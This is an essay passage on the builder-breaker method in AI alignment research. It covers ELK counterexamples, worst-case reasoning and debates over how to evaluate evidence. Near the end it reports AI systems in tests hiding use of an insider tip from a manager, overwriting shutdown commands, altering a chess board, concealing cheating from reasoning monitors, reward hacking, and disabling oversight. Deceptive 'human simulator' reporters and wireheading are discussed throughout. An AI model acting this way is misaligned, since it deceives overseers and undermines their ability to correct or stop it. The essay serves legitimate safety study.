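The players also leave out most of the details. The builder usually starts with a rough idea that could become many different strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Either player can be vague, like a mathematician giving an informal proof, as long as they could be precise if challenged.

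If the breaker runs out of counterexamples, the builder has a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments. If the builder runs out of strategies, the players have a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of, and perhaps a reason to believe the problem has no solution. Either result depends on how good the losing player was. A strategy may survive only because a weak breaker couldn't see what was wrong with it, so the game still needs people who are good at finding flaws.

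### Why any coherent failure counts

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) rejects any training method for which he can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He sets this high standard because most ways of preventing egregious misalignment work only if neural networks happen to learn some kinds of things and not others, and he would like a method that works whatever they learn.

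One reason is that failures might come too late to learn from. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that a method may work on AI systems of about human ability and fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find a replacement. Experiments on weaker systems might not reveal this in advance. Yudkowsky wants foresight for a similar reason.

The worst-case standard can also make research quicker. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice. Researchers can look for failures in very simple cases, because the method is supposed to work there too. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. However, the standard may be impossible to meet. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that seemed to work.

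A breaker's story can be wrong too. In one of Christiano's own stories, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. He then noticed that the AI's computer is part of that world, and a computer can't run a detailed simulation that includes itself. But his objection to the proposal also applied to an AI whose concepts were merely more fine-grained than ours, or just alien, so he concluded that the failure could probably still happen.

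In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to go back to looking for a new method. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". Shah had good reason to ask, because people had objected years earlier to iterated amplification, a proposal for building up good judgement by having AI assistants help with parts of a problem. One objection was that it might not handle translation if the people involved knew only one of the languages. Shah thought a later argument that persuaded Christiano was mostly a clearer version of this sort of objection. Christiano replied that he had probably never been without a failure story for iterated amplification, and that there was no clear line between changing a method a lot and starting a new one. So a counterexample shows that a proposal needs work, but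 in practice the builder can't always tell from it when to give up on the proposal.

Another commenter asked how the standard compares with ordinary paranoia and with security mindset in Yudkowsky's sense. Christiano didn't see much difference between his approach and ordinary paranoia. He placed security mindset later in the same process, when someone has gone a while without finding a failure story and starts trying to argue that none can exist. This account fits most of the rounds on ELK, in which the breaker finds a particular failure and the builder tries to block it.

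### Asking people who know more

The human simulator does well in training because it reaches the same conclusions as the people supplying the labels. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the footage, and then labels what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. Training should favour the direct translator here, because it gives the right answer while a reporter that simulates the observer repeats the observer's mistake.

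The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can with human concepts, like a person who systematically checked all 100 weaknesses. It misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the new labels no longer favour the direct translator. But a more capable AI might use some fact about transistors that people don't know to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to them. The direct translator would report this tampering, while the simulator would miss it.

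The builder then tries to expand what people can understand by giving them AI assistants to help them do science. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these assistants are honest and effective, although training them is also an unsolved problem. The operator can now use tricks that nobody understood before, and a simulator limited to the old human concepts will fail on them.

This time the breaker objects that teaching people what the predictor knows may take much more computation than training the predictor did. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its loss. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the available computation runs out before people learn everything the predictor knows,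 a reporter can simulate these better-informed people and still miss tampering that they can't recognize.

To save money, the builder suggests using gradient descent to search for the changes to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This is called imitative generalisation. The breaker answers that the best picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber, so people using it could predict the footage very well and still have no idea whether the diamond was there. Christiano and his co-authors call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

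*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that better labels won't be enough in the worst case. From then on, the builder no longer assumes that people can label cases where the two reporters disagree. This change is more like the move to hashes in Yudkowsky's password example.

### Penalising the bad reporter

If the labels can't separate the reporters, training could favour the good one for some other reason. The builder adds a penalty, so that training minimises

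L + λP

where L is the loss on the labelled questions, P is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. When both reporters have the same L, training favours the one with the lower P. The builder needs a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator.

Penalising complex reporters looks promising, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. But the breaker can make the predictor larger. The human simulator doesn't have to grow, because the person hasn't changed, but the dictionary may grow until it is more complex than the model of the person. The penalty then favours the human simulator.

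Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain what they see as objects that move, flicker or grow. The predictor tracks every cell. To translate from cells to objects, a reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so the information it needs grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The information needed to describe how the objects behave grows more slowly, so if the objects are big enough, simulating the people may be simpler than translating.

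Next, the builder penalises computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up gets slower as the predictor grows. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the answer to even a simple question might depend on a great many of them. If people can answer the training questions with fairly easy reasoning, simulating them could be quicker. The builder could choose harder questions, but both reporters might be equally unable to answer some of these, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and his co-authors find this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones and think a clever set of questions might still give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

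The builder can also exploit the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor may compute that a thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera shows much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the footage. So the builder penalises reporters that use results from late in the computation.

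In reply, the breaker describes a thief who first rigs the camera so well that nobody will notice, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A bad reporter can save time by outputting "safe" as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. The penalty favors this reporter because it answers quickly, before the theft.

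Another penalty targets reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it could work with almost any predictor, while a dictionary is useful for just one. The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises what its own predictor looks like and outputs nonsense when attached to any other. This reporter avoids the penalty because it works with only one predictor, but it still simulates a person when attached to that one.

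Combining this penalty with the one on complexity might help, because memorising a complicated predictor would make the reporter more complex. To defeat the combination, the breaker needs a predictor that is quick to describe but has a huge number of variables. A model of low-level physics could be like this, because vast numbers of atoms obey the same few laws. But such a predictor also has to represent the starting positions of everything in the room, including the people, which takes a lot of information. Christiano and his co-authors doubt that this rescues the proposal, but don't consider the question settled.

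### Comparing answers across cases

People can catch the human simulator by comparing its answers across many cases, even if each answer is believable. Suppose the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief in some set of cases. Sometimes the vault's actions have an innocent-looking property, X, that is really a step towards rigging the camera. The predictor calculates a 49 per cent chance of tampering given X. People can see X but don't know what it means, so they put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent.

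When X is present, the diamond will look safe about half the time, nearly always because of tampering. But to a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations for a safe-looking diamond, and either is enough on its own. The human simulator therefore splits that 50 per cent roughly equally, giving on average a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance of a successful defence. It almost never reports both together, although two unrelated events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator gives 49 per cent for tampering, 1 per cent for a successful defence and about 0.5 per cent for both (0.49 × 0.01), as expected for unrelated events.

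People could spot the human simulator's strange pattern without understanding how the tampering works. The builder proposes penalising patterns like this one.

The breaker imagines a reporter that starts by simulating a person and then adjusts its answers until people wouldn't find the pattern suspicious. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. It could get this by running the full predictor many times, but that would be slow. A model only slightly better than the person's may provide the same information. If the person's Bayes net has size N, the better model might have size 2N, while the predictor's has size 10¹² × N. The reporter could then use the better model many times and still need far less computation than the direct translator.

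Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and they leave open whether some consistency check would make cheating much harder than telling the truth.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't reject every proposal that loses the game, since a method that fails in the worst case might still be useful in an easier one. If people had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, it suggests training many reporters with different labels and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

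### What players practise

A breaker who has played these rounds can try several types of counterexample on the next proposal. They can ask whether a bad reporter could copy the people who supply the labels, whether the penalty still works when the predictor becomes enormous, and whether a bad reporter could recognise a check and pass it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a later contest, adds features that make a test case hard, including severe ontology mismatches. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds the obfuscated human simulator, a human simulator in scrambled form. Some proposals try to catch a human simulator by testing whether it helps predict what people will say elsewhere. They fail against the obfuscated version because the scrambling makes it useless for that prediction.

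Players also practise deciding which details matter. A test case must specify what the predictor represents and what the bad reporter does with that representation, but it can leave out irrelevant details such as who is president. In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares this with research on algorithms, where theorists often start from a vague hard case. He says that people learn to tell vague stories well by making many of them precise and building intuitions from the results. Both players gain from a good counterexample. Abram Demski, who has proposed a probabilistic version of the game, prefers to think of it as cooperative in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*.

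In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work on ELK, the Center said it wanted readers to understand its methods well enough to start doing the research themselves. Reading the rounds mostly exercises the ability to recognize a counterexample, because each one comes straight after the proposal. Readers who stop before each counterexample and try to find one themselves practise a harder skill.

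Players find flaws on request, and they know roughly what a flaw looks like, namely a bad reporter that does well in training. Christiano and his co-authors report that the game gave them quick feedback and helped them make rapid progress on ELK. They didn't measure whether players got better at finding flaws, or whether any improvement carried over to other kinds of proposal.

### How the Center uses the method now

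*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still describes the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as builder–breaker and gives the work on ELK as an example. If a method's success depends on unknown facts, such as how advanced AI systems generalise, ARC's researchers assume the worst instead of extrapolating from current systems. They also run experiments, but mainly to generate and probe theoretical ideas. On its theory page, ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but accepts this limitation so that it can go through many ideas quickly.

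The Center no longer focuses mainly on reporters and vaults. According to a copy of its home page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, it was working on formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which describe how a network's internal calculations produce its behavior. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director says the aim is to use such explanations to detect and correct misalignment.

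This work grew out of the ELK game. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The direct translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor represents a consistent world, while the human simulator's would be consistent because the simulator searches for a story that a person would believe. An explanation of the network's internal calculations might reveal this difference even if the answers didn't. At the time, they called the idea vague and had no algorithm for it.

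It's less clear how much researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still play the game itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of them writes that the agenda has developed a great deal over about 15 months, and that the earlier bird's-eye view lacks much of what they now consider central. The earlier account is therefore better evidence of how they chose their problems before the change than of how they work today.

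## Can the hunt for counterexamples mislead researchers?

Under the worst-case standard, a breaker can defeat a proposal that would have worked in practice. A critic who applies this standard outside the ELK game may reject good ideas because of failures that will never happen.

### Guarding against opposite errors

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, which Demski posted in September 2022, treats the game as cooperative because both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker is mainly responsible for keeping them from accepting a plan that fails, and the builder for keeping them from discarding one that works.

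The builder is looking for an argument for safety that Demski calls robust. It has at least five properties:

1. It states its assumptions clearly.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
3. There are as few assumptions as possible.
4. Each step of the reasoning is sound.
5. The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

Demski thinks the game is a good way to understand Yudkowsky's security mindset, and the list does resemble Coral's advice to shorten the safety story.

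One design he admires is the quantilizer. An ordinary optimiser picks the highest-scoring action, which may be disastrous in a way the score doesn't reflect. A quantilizer starts with a set of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so if the original actions cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 100,000. The argument works for almost any definition of catastrophe, however the scoring goes wrong. But it depends on the original actions being that safe, and the guarantee weakens as the quantilizer picks from a smaller fraction of them, until at the best millionth there is no guarantee.

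Demski would also like a plan to survive the loss of an assumption. Suppose a plan has three arguments for its safety, one resting on assumptions A and B, another on A and C, and another on B and C. If A turns out to be false, the argument from B and C still stands. He defines the safety margin as the number of assumptions that can fail without defeating every argument, which is one here. A single argument has a margin of zero, and he says he would love to have even that for an AI safety measure. He also warns that researchers could inflate the margin by counting arguments that don't meet their own standards.

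A helpful breaker looks for a counterexample that defeats as many similar proposals as possible. If the best they can find is a fiddly technical objection, Demski considers this a good sign because it suggests the plan is plausible and needs more detail.

### Ten coins or a billion

In Demski's version of the game, the builder can argue that a plan will probably work, rather than that it works even in the worst case. The breaker then needs a counterexample plausible enough to make that conclusion doubtful. The breaker can also win by showing a gap in the reasoning, with a case that fits all the builder's assumptions and still ends badly.

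He gives an example in the comments. The builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker answers that they might all come up tails. Under the worst-case standard, this defeats the plan no matter how many coins there are. In Demski's version, the players work out how likely it is. For n fair and independent flips, the probability is (1/2)ⁿ. With ten coins that is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, which may be far too high if all tails means a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the probability, which starts with a decimal point and about 301 million zeros.

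A good breaker would then ask whether the flips are independent. If someone might have supplied coins with tails on both sides, extra coins protect no better than the seven keys on one disk.

Demski also tells players not to dismiss a counterexample just because it is improbable. It may show that the breaker could easily invent many others like it, and together they may be too likely to ignore.

### Mistaking an objection for a forecast

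Demski thinks outsiders often misread what breakers say. His example is wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what people meant to reward. He could easily forgive someone for reading a lot of alignment literature and concluding that researchers are confident that systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) will wirehead.

The breaker actually claims that rewards can't rule out wireheading, because a system that only wants the reward can do just as well in training, like the human simulator in the ELK game. Demski adds that if a plan relied on the system wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't, and the plan would be about as doomed. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who replied to the post, questioned whether the two failures were equally likely.

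The builder can answer the wireheading objection with an idea that Demski credits to Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets feedback only on the situation it is in. If it tampers with the reward signal, it gets a high reward, so no feedback ever contradicts the idea that its goal is to maximise whatever number the reward circuit produces. But if people can also give feedback on hypothetical situations, they can give a low score to one in which the system tampers with the signal. Demski calls this significant headway. The breaker can still reply that the system might manipulate the people who judge the hypothetical situations.

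None of these moves includes an estimate of how often wireheading would happen. Someone who learnt about alignment mainly from counterexamples could easily know of many dangers without knowing which to expect.

### Turner's objection

Turner's main complaint was that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". By then, their work may no longer address the real problem.

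In his example, developers train a network to predict data and imitate people, and then reward it for approaching a diamond. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't yet contain a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would therefore strengthen its concept of a diamond, and the part that might have learnt to chase rewards would get too little reinforcement to develop. He admitted that he might be wrong, but he often saw people conclude from a breaker's argument that basic reinforcement learning obviously wouldn't work, and then look for extremely complicated ways around a danger that might not exist. He would rather ask which training settings create the danger. Researchers could take such a network, find the concepts behind its decisions, and watch how further training changes them.

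Turner also thought that the right response to uncertainty depends on the decision. People who had to commit to a scheme tomorrow should add up the risks as they currently see them, but people deciding what to study shouldn't abandon an idea because of uncertainty if an experiment could settle much of it.

Demski replied that the builder can make Turner's argument about the diamond. He compared the game to a search through a tree of ideas, in which players can return to an unpromising branch if the others turn out worse. He suspected that Turner was describing people who treat a counterexample as conclusive and forget to return to the idea. If the breaker exposes an assumption that an experiment could test, the builder can test it next.

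But Demski admitted to a bias against this sort of experiment, because he doesn't see how to extend today's observations to highly capable future systems with high confidence. He compared doing so to working out what lies over the next hill by looking only at the near side. He also suspected that a large enough network would already contain, by chance, small parts that model the training process, so training would have to favour the parts people want over these.

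Turner conceded that he hadn't distinguished the ideal game from the game as he believed people usually played it. He was criticising the usual practice as he imperfectly remembered it. He also agreed that his point was mostly that people can settle some questions by experiment instead of argument.

They still disagreed about the network. Turner expected training to favour parts that don't model the training process, because they are simpler. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably favoured such parts would basically solve deceptive AI for him, but as far as he knew nobody had found one. He argued that the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of that universe. Turner answered that his claim was weaker. The system might eventually model its training and perhaps deceive people, but not right away, and by then its early learning would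 have influenced what came later.

Turner also pointed out that the breaker could object to any loss function, even a perfect one, by telling the story of a part that cares only about low loss. He doubted that Demski believed no loss function could be safe. Such an objection might be true, but it doesn't help researchers choose between proposals, because it counts equally against all of them.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

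In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that people assume things will go badly for several different reasons, and that they often confuse these reasons. The right reply to someone who calls a failure far-fetched depends on which reason one has for assuming it.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for ways to defeat the plan | Bad cases are rare, but the search selects for them |
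| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It's about as likely as I say, so let's argue about the actual frequencies |
| A solution to a hard case also works in easier ones | It may be unlikely, but a solution would work whatever happens |
| Work makes the most difference if things are worse than expected | It's unlikely, but this is where I can help most |
| Many unlikely failures could each ruin the plan | This one probably won't happen, but it's still worth preventing |

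His example of an unlikely failure is a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and poisoning it. He thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but for this reason a breaker can be right to worry about a list of failures even though each one is unlikely.

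Simple mathematics also supports the argument about where work makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent but only about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. A little progress therefore raises p about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at either extreme. Someone who expects things to go well should prepare for a worse world than they expect, and someone who expects disaster should prepare for a better one.

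Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse cases where something is searching for bad outcomes with cases where bad outcomes are common, and says he had just caught himself doing this. A misaligned AI that wants to get past its overseers will use any gap they leave, so closing nine gaps out of ten achieves little. Gradient descent, however, doesn't search for harmful models. If a few harmful models could pass through training undetected, the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce. A breaker who proves that one exists hasn't shown that training is likely to produce it.

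The ELK game tries to solve the hard cases first. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography, where researchers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening.

In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, someone whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions expected most of them to make the problem impossible. No learning algorithm can do well on every conceivable pattern in its data, so it has to assume some patterns are more likely than others. This commenter was more optimistic that many assumptions based on experiments would hold up to human-level AI. Another commenter replied that some worst-case goals are sensible even in machine learning. For example, designers can guarantee that a system does nearly as well as the best of a given set of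 strategies, even though they can't guarantee good predictions whatever happens. The second commenter hoped that a robot not deliberately murdering its owner was a similarly sensible goal, though nobody knew if it was feasible.

### Does training have an adversary?

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares thinking about AI safety to thinking about computer security, because a system smarter than its designers may optimise in ways they didn't foresee. Quintin Pope disputes the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), where he puts the chance of doom at about 5 per cent.

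He argues that a security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't change to defeat it. This is Shlegeris's point about how common the harmful models are. The remaining 1 per cent could still be a serious problem, because a laboratory that used the method on 100 systems should expect about one misaligned AI, and Yudkowsky thinks one is enough to kill everyone.

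Pope also thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be reliable. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, while in Yudkowsky's password example, adding the salt after the hash instead of before it would make the salt nearly useless. Doubling a model's size without changing anything else also usually works fine. These examples show that a model's performance is hard to destroy by accident, but they don't show whether its goals are equally hard to get wrong.

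Pope accepts that some parts of alignment involve adversaries. Users try to trick models into breaking their rules, and a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He wants to avoid creating such an AI, and he argues that the possibility of one in the future doesn't make current training adversarial.

A reader objected that the whole point of AI is that it thinks, so designers have to ask what will happen when it thinks about their safety measures. Pope and the reader agreed that a misaligned AI would be an enemy and that the training process isn't one, but they disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI. Pope thought that large pretrained models had enormously improved AI's ability to infer what people want from limited examples. The reader thought that most choices of training data and loss function would produce a misaligned AI, so people needed security mindset to choose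 well.

Pope joked that security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and imagined a parenting book on how to prove that they will have exactly the intended goals. Someone replying to Pope thought it did help with intelligent children who think for themselves, for example when a teacher carefully chooses enough examples for pupils to work out the correct rule. The ELK builder also needs examples that identify the correct rule, and doesn't have them when the labelled cases fit both reporters.

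*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a system can put pressure on false assumptions just by learning. Suppose developers reward an AI programmer for good code and penalise security holes. Eventually it writes a program with a hole they can't see, and they give it the highest reward, which reinforces whatever made the hole hard to see. This can happen without anyone intending it, but it depends on how often such holes appear by chance and how often the developers miss them. A commenter objected that false assumptions can also cause disasters in systems that learn nothing, such as nuclear reactors.

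### The price of false alarms

In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the writer lc argues that computer security rewards people for predicting too many failures. A researcher who lists everything that could go wrong gets credit for the predictions that come true, while people forget the others. Someone who correctly says that a weakness doesn't matter gets little credit, because this seems obvious afterwards. Predictions of disaster also make security researchers seem more important and more worth paying.

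Beginners also tend not to realise how much the defenders have already thought about. They easily invent attacks that sound convincing and almost work, but fail because of some detail they didn't know. lc calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for imagining threats that aren't on the board. A player who sees ghosts misses good moves and loses track of their real weaknesses.

Security researchers deal with this by giving no credit for a flaw until someone has demonstrated it, at least in a toy program. Their slogan, which is ruder in the original, amounts to "proof of concept or get out". lc illustrates why with an imaginary 1980s conversation between a partygoer and the developer of a network program. The partygoer guesses correctly that a message longer than the space allowed for it could make the program run an attacker's instructions, but is wrong about how, so the two agree on a defence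 against an attack that doesn't work.

In another version of the story, the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, finds that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with a working attack that puts its instructions in a different part of memory. This time they choose a defence that stops the attack. An attacker later gets around this defence too, but the developer at least starts from a correct understanding of how the program fails.

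One commenter pointed out that this remedy has a limit in alignment, because nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence. The commenter suggested that people without a proof of concept should admit they are unsure.

Pope gives examples of false alarms in machine learning. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other, were too finicky to have worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked in less than 24 hours. Many learning theorists also had theoretical reasons to expect that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They were wrong, and today's leading AI systems use such networks.

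### Which predicted failures have people observed?

The argument about evidence sharpened after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book's theory makes no predictions that anyone can test on present systems. The three have a stake in the answer because they co-founded Mechanize, a company whose critics, they say, expect its work to destroy the world.

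They compare worrying that an AI is only pretending to be friendly to worrying that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The comparison is a good warning against treating a counterexample as a forecast. However, nobody has trained the colleague by rewarding whatever looked generous, and the breaker is worried about that kind of selection.

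A commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones would prove little. The commenter also complained that people dismiss such behaviour as artificial when experimenters do produce it.

Barnett and colleagues accept that sycophancy, where a model flatters or agrees with its users too readily, and reward hacking, where it earns rewards without doing the task properly, are real and concerning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. These cases fit the prediction that training on feedback can teach a model to please the source of the feedback. Barnett and his colleagues, writing about the models of 2025, answer that the bad behaviours Yudkowsky and Soares list are rare and typically human, and that developers have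 made chatbots much more controllable by noticing problems and fixing them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review for the UK AI Security Institute, covers more dramatic failures that researchers have seen in tests. In one test, a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip, and its written reasoning sometimes included a plan to hide its use of the tip from its manager. In others, agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board, and models overwrote a command to shut them down. There are also signs that models learn not to mention cheating in their written reasoning when researchers monitor it to prevent cheating. This closely resembles the flaw in the deception detector in *AGI Ruin*.

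Summerfield and colleagues don't think such tests justify strong claims either way about whether current AI systems scheme, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were excited when Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learnt sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

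People who test AI can make the same mistake. In one study of scheming, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. If the model then disables an oversight mechanism, this shows that it can, but gives little evidence of how often it would without those instructions. Turner's advice to run an experiment is therefore not enough on its own, because researchers also need a control condition and a more mundane explanation to test against the alarming one.

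*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bears more directly on Demski and Turner's disagreement. The researchers compared models from different stages of training in the family of OpenAI's o3, and found that reasoning about how a grader would judge the answer became more common as training went on. This fits both Demski's concern that systems will learn to model the process that gives them feedback and Turner's claim that they won't do so right away. But a model can evidently reason about a grader without always trying to please it. Models in the o3 family occasionally recognised that their preferences were being tested and then chose against what they were told the grader wanted. This was rare in that family but much more common in GPT-5.5, though only when the information about the grader was in the user's prompt.

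## How can researchers find the flaws in their own proposals?

A researcher working alone has to be both builder and breaker. Yudkowsky thinks the people behind an important plan should look for its flaws themselves, even when critics are available. This is hard, partly because people easily accept arguments for conclusions they already believe.

### Judging one's own argument in disguise

If people find more faults in other people's arguments than in their own, they may be going easy on themselves, or the other arguments may be worse. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) separated these explanations by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

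The researchers recruited 237 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant solved five short logic problems by choosing one of five answers and explaining the choice. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their answer. For one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other person's.

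About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the 108 others in that analysis, 56 per cent rejected the explanation they had written a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how critical people became. Rejecting the explanation meant keeping the answer that participants believed was theirs, and people generally give their own opinions more weight than other people's (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*). In the first experiment, 41 per cent of those who had originally been right rejected their own correct answer, compared with 66 per cent of those who had been wrong, so participants could partly tell good arguments from bad ones.

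In the second experiment, participants were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones while defending their own. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change it. The 86 people in the main analysis abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (24 and 20 per cent). When they later reread their own arguments, believing a stranger had written them, they rejected 43 per cent of those for right answers and 69 per cent of those for wrong ones.

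Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine piece about the study, points out that the people who spotted the trick tended to do well on the problems. Some of the others may not have been paying attention. Participants earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, whereas a researcher may have spent months on a proposal. Caring more could make researchers more careful or more attached to the plan.

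The disguise also made participants think both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement matters more, since people also check a stranger's argument only superficially if they agree with its conclusion. If so, pretending that a colleague wrote the proposal may not help researchers much, because they need some reason to doubt that it works.

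### Writing out the safety story

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI ends with an exercise meant to create this kind of doubt. Coral warns that it probably won't work. It has four steps:

1. Write down the safety story for the system.
2. Ask whether the story includes all the factual assumptions.
3. Rewrite each assumption until it describes the world without mentioning what anyone wants to happen.
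4. Put "I believe" in front of each one and ask whether that's true.

Amber has trouble with the third step. She first assumes that the login system keeps attackers out, but this only restates the goal. When Coral asks why an attacker would fail to guess a password, Amber says it's too hard to guess. But what counts as "too hard" depends on what the designer wants. Amber then tries "high-enough entropy" and "sufficient entropy", which have the same problem, because neither specifies how much entropy the password has or how many guesses the attacker can make.

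Coral's version does:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
- The system rejects attempts less than one second apart.
- The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
- The attacker has fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections.

Someone can now check whether these claims add up to a safe system. If passwords are random, 50 bits means 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, equally likely possibilities. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections that each make one attempt per second can make about 8 × 10¹¹ attempts. The chance of guessing a given password is therefore

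(8 × 10¹¹) / (1.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 per cent.

The designer can also see that the claim about the password's entropy matters most. Ten times as many connections would raise the attacker's chance to only about 0.7 per cent. But each bit of entropy the password lacks doubles the chance, so a password with 40 bits instead of 50 has about a 70 per cent chance of being guessed within the month.

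The claim about entropy is also the hardest to believe, because people usually choose their own passwords. If someone's password is one of a million equally likely ones, an attacker with 300,000 connections will find it within about four seconds. This assumption fails first, and the designer can replace it by having the computer assign passwords. Ten characters picked at random from the 26 letters and ten digits have almost 52 bits of entropy. The new story depends on users not writing these awkward passwords on notes stuck to their screens, and the designer has to ask whether they believe that too.

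Coral doesn't want people to make a show of doubting everything. Sometimes they will examine an assumption and decide they do believe it, and that's a fine result.

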